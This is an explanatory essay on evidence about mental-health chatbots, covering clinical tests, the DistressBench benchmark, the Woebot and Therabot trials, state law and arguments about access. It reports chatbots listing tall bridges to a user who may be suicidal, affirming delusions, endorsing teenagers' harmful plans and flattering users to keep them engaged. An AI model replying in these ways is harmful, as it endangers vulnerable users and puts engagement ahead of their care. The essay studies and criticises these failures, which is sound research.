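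### What tests of later systems found

Moore and colleagues wrote ten messages, two each suggesting suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and sent them to GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models with instructions that summarised good clinical practice. Every model replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, while 16 human therapists did so 93% of the time. In one message, a person believed they were dead, and no model corrected them. In another, a person who had just lost their job asked about tall bridges in New York, and GPT-4o expressed sympathy and then named some.

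Five commercial therapy chatbots did worse, at around 50%, but each was tested on only ten messages, so that figure is rough. The researchers left out products that they could not confirm ran on language models, so the result is weak evidence about scripted ones. They also tested for stigma, using survey questions such as whether the model would work closely with a person who had schizophrenia. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. That question is an odd one for software, which has no co-workers, and Moore and colleagues concede that survey answers may not match how a model treats a user.

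Clark, a psychiatrist in Boston, posed as three troubled teenagers and pressed ten chatbots to endorse six bad ideas, such as leaving school or dating a teacher. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%. Nine of those endorsements were for a depressed girl's plan to spend a month alone in her room; excluding that plan, the rate was 20%. Replika endorsed three of its six proposals, and ChatGPT endorsed one. Replika and two other chatbots also approved when the girl spoke of joining her AI friends "in eternity", which Clark meant as a euphemism for suicide, though he doubted that they had recognized it as one. None endorsed cocaine. The sample was small and Clark scored the responses alone, but he chose situations that therapists for adolescents often face.

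Researchers at Columbia University ran a larger test of ChatGPT in August 2025, described in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. They wrote 79 prompts with signs of psychosis and 79 ordinary ones, and gave them all to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians then rated the 474 replies without knowing which version had produced them. The odds of a worse rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic prompts in the free version, and nine times higher in GPT-5, the paid default at the time.

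Odds are easy to misread. If 2% of replies to ordinary prompts were rated poor, odds 43 times higher would mean that about 47% of replies to psychotic prompts were, not 86%. Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here’s Why* (2026) reports more plainly that about half of the replies to delusional prompts were appropriate in the group's tests, which by then included Google's Gemini. One prompt came from a woman convinced that a clone had replaced her husband, and ChatGPT offered to help her "spot the clues".

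*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and listed what a good reply to each should contain. The researchers, at Scale AI, then scored 25 models. The median model met 71% of the weighted criteria and the best met 88%. The median model passed 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, but only 46% of those for calming the situation down. In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. In a sample of these conversations, only about one in 18 offered no route to a human.

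Dangerous replies look less common than one would expect from the 2025 tests, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The scored conversations were also short. None had more than five user messages, and most of the longer ones had three, whereas Rottenberg's went on for months. When testers deliberately pushed one model through 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, 18 contained at least one violation, most often flattery or agreement that kept the user engaged. Some of the scoring would also trouble Zeavin, since a model could lose marks for failing to name a crisis service of the kind she distrusts.

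### Why there is no rate of harm

Some users believe that a chatbot kept them alive. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) said that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey did not ask about this, which makes the answers harder to dismiss. But everyone surveyed had used Replika for more than a month, so the survey left out people who had tried it and given up, and anyone who had died. No one can check what the thirty would have done without it. The Replika of late 2021 also had replies scripted by clinical psychologists and sent users to a crisis line when they typed certain words, so Clark may have tested a rather different product.

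The two findings would be compatible even if the product had not changed, because a program that is always available and nearly always agrees could help a lonely student through a terrible night and also warmly agree with a girl who wants to stop seeing people.

To calculate a rate of harm, researchers would need to know how many vulnerable people use a chatbot, how many of them come to harm, and how many would have done so without it. Case reports supply part of the second number. OpenAI's data help with the first, showing that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. NPR put that at more than 1.35 million people, based on the company's count of 900 million users. Nobody knows how many of them the replies helped, harmed or did not affect. Rottenberg's mother believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to others.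 ChatGPT had also recommended 988, and no one can know what would have happened if her daughter had not used the chatbot.

Test prompts measure how often a model replies badly to messages that researchers chose for their difficulty, not how often real users send such messages or act on the answers. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an experiment in which 34.4% of conversations with character chatbots left the user psychologically worse off. That figure is especially easy to misuse because the users were simulated. Columbia's researchers say they have no reason to think that chatbots alone can cause psychosis. They suspect that the reported cases involved people who were already close to it.

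Zeavin's objection to Tessa does not depend on how often the chatbot caused harm. A service for people with eating disorders should expect questions about weight, and one user's test was enough to show that Tessa was unfit to answer them. Stevie Chancellor, one of Moore's co-authors, applied the same standard to the whole field on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. She said that if a company markets something as a therapist, it has to cope with serious illness as well as everyday worries. A general claim that chatbots do more harm than good would require the missing data on how often they harm and help users.

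### What the law covers

In the United States, states set most of the rules on AI therapy, and those rules differ. In August 2025, according to The Week, Illinois barred licensed therapists from using AI to make treatment decisions or communicate with clients, and barred companies from advertising chatbots as therapy unless a licensed professional is involved. California, Nevada and Utah also have restrictions. As of July 2026, the FDA had not approved any therapy app that runs on a large language model, according to Columbia Magazine.

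The Illinois law depends heavily on titles and labels. Its advertising rule might not have applied to Tessa, which NEDA promoted as a "prevention resource", to Replika, which its maker sells as a companion, or to ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not market as treatment. Koko's helpers did almost exactly what Illinois now forbids therapists to do, but they were volunteers.

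## Whether chatbots work and whether they widen access

### The shortage of human care

Defenders of therapy chatbots usually begin with how bad the alternative is. Tom Insel, the former head of the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), told KFF Health News that most people who need care do not get it and that, of those who do, 40% receive "minimally acceptable care". He called the status quo "really crappy" and sees technology as part of the remedy. Galatzer-Levy, Aranovich and Insel (2023), in *Can Mental Health Care Become More Human by Becoming More Digital?*, argued that remote treatment had already made care more convenient and easier to get.

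Nicholas Jacobson, one of the developers of Therabot, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. Giving each of those patients eight one-hour sessions would take one provider 12,800 hours, or about seven years of full-time work with no paperwork and no new patients.

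Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, made a different argument, which doesn't depend on a shortage of therapists. The introduction to *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), which reports Woebot's first trial, notes that up to 75% of the college students who need clinical services do not use them, although campuses commonly offer them free or cheaply. It concludes that stigma is the main obstacle. If so, hiring more counsellors will do little for a student who can't face seeing one. Vince Lahey, a chatbot user in Arizona, told KFF Health News that he shares more with the programs because "I don't care about their perception of me". He keeps using them even though they sometimes berate him or lead him into fights with his ex-wife.

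Chatbots are also cheap and always available. NHS patients can use Wysa's exercises at any hour, and Dartmouth researchers saw Therabot use rise in the middle of the night. KFF Health News found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store. One charged $690 a year, which would buy an uninsured patient a few hours with a therapist.

Cass, the company that operated Tessa, went further and said on its website that "any help is a good thing", as the New Statesman reported. Tessa was a counterexample, because it gave dieting advice, which is worse than no advice for someone with an eating disorder. Insel and Darcy's case requires only that chatbots help people on average and do not draw them away from something better. Insel also has doubts. He says language models are good at affirming what people feel, as a friend would, but psychotherapy is mostly meant to make people address what they have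 been avoiding.

### What Zeavin hears in "democratize"

Zeavin agrees that there is a shortage of mental health care. In a pandemic-era essay published by the venture capital firm a16z, she wrote that such care is "so broken that we're desperate for solutions". But she objects to what companies sell as the solution. She told Bender and Hanna that "democratize" is "often a kind of code word for scale and profit". She was discussing Crisis Text Line, whose chief executive had described it as a tech startup.

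In her a16z essay, Zeavin points out that people can often use apps that promise to democratize care only if their employer's insurance covers them or they pay for them themselves, so some cost little less than an office visit. This is a fair criticism of services that employ human therapists, but it applies less to Wysa's consumer chatbot or the basic version of ChatGPT, which are free.

Free chatbots raise her other worry, that poorer people will get a machine while richer people see a therapist. In 2021 she told Mad in America, speaking of teletherapy in general, that "less good care might be pushed onto communities that are already vulnerable" in the name of access. On the podcast she said that people who can't afford one-to-one therapy depend on services like Crisis Text Line. When she said that people with less money "get shunted to this service", she was talking about a planned JPMorgan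 chatbot for investment advice. *The Distance Cure* comes closest to addressing mental-health chatbots. In a passage quoted by MindSite News, she warns that algorithmic treatment by technology companies exposes patients to bias and mistreatment, "furthering inequalities".

She doesn't explain how this would happen, but an insurer or a university could plausibly use a free chatbot as an excuse to spend less on counsellors, while people who can pay privately would not notice the difference. If that happened, poorer people would use chatbots more than richer people, and would use them in place of human care.

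### The volunteer and the bot

Zeavin compares the bot with the trained volunteer, another mid-century way of treating many people cheaply. Her examples are Alcoholics Anonymous and the suicide hotline, which the Anglican vicar Chad Varah introduced in Britain in 1953. She says the hotline volunteer was originally an anonymous peer with no authority over the caller, rather like a fellow member of a congregation.

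The hotline already had much of what defenders now claim for chatbots, since it was free and anonymous. Zeavin told Williams that such peer services drew in many people who could not get professional care or did not want it. She also does not insist that cheap care must match the expensive kind. In her a16z essay, she recalls a 1918 speech in which Freud expected that treating people on a large scale would mean mixing the "pure gold" of analysis with the copper of suggestion. Zeavin is happy with that mixture as long as patients can have it free.

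This history shows that an organisation able to recruit and supervise volunteers has an option besides a chatbot or nothing, the two that defenders compare. If it buys a chatbot, it has decided against paying for people. NEDA's helpline is the obvious example, but it also shows the limits of relying on volunteers, who could not keep up with demand. Hotlines also don't provide a course of treatment, however good the call.

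Zeavin's comparison is therefore a stronger argument against funding chatbots than against using them, because a health service can decide to hire people next year, but a student who is awake and miserable tonight doesn't have that option.

### What Woebot's first trial found

Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran the Woebot trial in early 2017. They used social media to recruit 70 people aged 18 to 28 from an American university community, all of whom reported symptoms of depression or anxiety. A computer randomly assigned 34 to Woebot and 36 to an NIMH e-book about depression in college students. Both groups answered questionnaires at the start and again two to three weeks later. Darcy was an author and the company, then called Woebot Labs, is among the paper's affiliations, so this was partly a test by the maker.

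The main measure was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. People score each symptom from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. At the end, the Woebot group averaged 11.14 and the e-book group 13.67, both in the range for moderate depression (10 to 14).

For example, a student whose score changes by that much might start out feeling low, sleeping badly and being tired nearly every day, which gives her nine points. She has also lost her appetite and her interest in things on more than half the days (two points each) and is restless on several days (one point), for a total of 14. After two weeks the restlessness has gone and she has trouble with appetite and interest on only several days, so her score is 11. She is better, but she still feels low, sleeps badly and is tired nearly every day, and she is still moderately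 depressed.

The invented student resembles the real students in the Woebot group. The researchers looked at individual symptoms in that group and found that restlessness or slowed movement, appetite and interest improved most, while low mood, sleep and energy barely changed.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated Woebot's effect on depression at 0.44 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Woebot user would have a lower depression score than a randomly chosen e-book reader about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if Woebot had no effect.

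Even this modest result is uncertain. In the e-book group 31% of participants dropped out, against 9% in the Woebot group, and the researchers used statistical estimates for the missing data. Everyone knew which treatment they had. Woebot did no better than the e-book on anxiety, and the researchers did not check whether the gain in mood lasted. The e-book also contained no CBT, so the trial could not show whether the conversation had helped or whether the same exercises on a web page would have done as well. The trial gives the defenders some support, because the script appeared to improve mood more than a free e-book did. It provides little evidence that chatbots widen access, since the participants were mostly white and belonged to a university community.

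### Therabot and the waitlist

The Therabot trial was larger and tested a generative chatbot. Its researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 participants used Therabot with prompts encouraging them to continue, and for another four they could use it without prompts. The other 104 went on a waitlist. Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, who led the trial, had also built the program.

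Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported that Therabot users improved more than people on a waitlist on depression, anxiety and disordered eating. Dartmouth highlighted an average 51% fall in symptoms among users with depression. A fall of that size would take someone's PHQ-9 score from 14 to about 7, which counts as mild, and is a far bigger change than Woebot's.

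But the 51% comes from comparing Therabot's users with themselves eight weeks earlier. People tend to join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and some would have improved without the app. If depression scores in the waitlist group had fallen by 20% (an invented figure), the app could account for only 31 of the 51 percentage points.

A waitlist group measures that background improvement. Both groups live through the same eight weeks and fill in the same forms, so if the app group improves more, that is good evidence that being given the app helped. The comparison can't show which part of the experience helped, because the app's users got daily attention and expected to get better, as well as reading what Therabot wrote to them. People on a waitlist may also be disappointed or delay looking for help elsewhere, and either would make the app look more effective than it is. The comparison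 also can't show whether a volunteer or a workbook would have helped more.

Jacobson nevertheless told Dartmouth that the results were "comparable to what we would see" with gold-standard cognitive therapy. The trial had no comparison group treated by therapists, so he was comparing his participants with people in other studies.

Bender and Hanna, not Zeavin, raised the same problem with the Tessa trial, which did not compare the chatbot with volunteers. The objection is consistent with Zeavin's history of the hotline, but waitlist trials can still be useful. They test whether a chatbot is better than no care, which is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get none. A charity about to close a helpline needs a comparison with the volunteers the chatbot would replace.

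Researchers also supervised Therabot, reviewing its conversations and standing ready to step in if a participant became suicidal or the program replied badly. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health, and he told VTDigger that he imagines patients using Therabot to get through exercises a therapist has set. The supervision and Heinz's comments support Zeavin's view that care needs a person involved somewhere. They also make the trial weak evidence for unsupervised chatbots. Heinz and his colleagues wrote that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", so their result can't be cited in support of Replika.

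### Comparisons with human care

The most awkward result for Zeavin comes from a trial that did include clinicians. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports that four weeks of Woebot was "noninferior" to a clinician-led CBT group at reducing depression. Noninferior means no worse than the established treatment by more than a margin researchers consider tolerable. A scripted chatbot that could meet that standard would be a much cheaper alternative to some human care.

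However, the review gives no effect size and found no report of significance testing, so chance could account for much of the result. Four weeks is also short. A script can copy a CBT group more easily than other human treatments, because the leader teaches everyone the same exercises. The trial has no bearing on whether a chatbot can do what a psychoanalyst does with a patient who treats the analyst as a disapproving parent.

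Pooling the trials does not settle whether chatbots work. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, a meta-analysis, covers studies whose outcomes range from depression and loneliness to headache management and quality of life with irritable bowel syndrome. Some of the studies, including a six-week study of Woebot, compared a chatbot with an active alternative. An average across such different studies would be hard to apply to any one product, especially ChatGPT.

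Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University, who specialises in trials of digital health products, told KFF Health News that "we don't have any good evidence it works", and blamed the FDA for not telling developers how to test their products. She is too harsh if "works" means doing better than nothing, since Therabot did, but about right if it means doing as well as a person. The small 2026 trial of Wysa found no benefit for depression, so one chatbot's success does not mean another will work.

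### Who uses chatbots, and who then sees a professional

KFF, a health research organisation, has polled American adults on how they use AI. About three in ten of those aged 18 to 29 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in the previous year. Uninsured adults were roughly twice as likely as insured adults to report using AI tools. Nearly 60% of the adults who used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a professional.

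Both sides can use the figure on insurance. Defenders can say that chatbots are reaching people whom American health care leaves out, and Zeavin can say that people without money are getting a chatbot instead of a therapist. They disagree only about what would have happened without the chatbots. If uninsured adults are also younger on average, age may explain some of the gap between them and insured adults.

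The 60% who did not see a professional are just as ambiguous. They must include people with small worries who needed no professional and people who could not have paid for one. They may also include some who would have made an appointment if the chatbot had not made them feel looked after. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told KFF Health News that people who wrongly believe they have had treatment may delay getting it. Only users who would otherwise have made an appointment would confirm Zeavin's fear that chatbots replace human care, and the poll does not show how many there are. Around four in ten users saw a professional as well, so chatbots do not always replace human care.

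### A chatbot that refers people to therapists

The best evidence that a chatbot can widen access comes from one that handles referrals and doesn't offer therapy. Limbic, a British company, makes the chatbot, which appears on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies, the English service for anxiety and depression. It takes visitors through the questions they must answer to refer themselves, including questionnaires about their symptoms, and sends the answers to the clinic. A human therapist then usually treats the patient, in person or by telephone.

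Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, compared services that adopted the chatbot with services that did not (14 of each, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health). Referrals rose by 15% at services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others. The rise was 29% among people from ethnic minorities. The company's own account on Springer Nature Communities, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, gives increases of 39% for Asian patients and 40% for Black patients. Referrals of non-binary people rose by 179%, though such a large percentage often means the starting number was small.

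Every author worked for Limbic. The services were not assigned at random, so those that chose the chatbot may have been improving in other ways. Some patients said they liked not dealing with a human who might judge them. But in an independent commentary, *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, Sin (2024) points out that the ordinary web form had no human in it either, and suggests that the chatbot's encouragement may have kept people going through a long list of painful questions.

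Sin also asks what happened to the extra patients, since more referrals may only move the bottleneck further along. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* gives grounds for that worry. It examined the same national programme, under its earlier name, in four south London boroughs. Most ethnic minority groups there were less likely than White British patients to be assessed after a referral, and those who were assessed were less likely to start treatment.

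Losses like these reduce the gain but don't eliminate it. If 60% of referred patients get an assessment and 70% of those start treatment, 100 referrals lead to 42 people in treatment and 129 lead to 54. The extra 12 can start treatment only if the clinic has enough therapists to see them.

Zeavin does not appear to have commented on Limbic. The study counts against any claim that automation must leave disadvantaged groups with worse care, and it gives some support to Darcy's point about stigma. But it also fits Zeavin's argument about funding, because the chatbot was useful only as a way into a free service staffed by people. Sin adds that people with the most severe symptoms, or without the skills or means to get online, may never reach the website.
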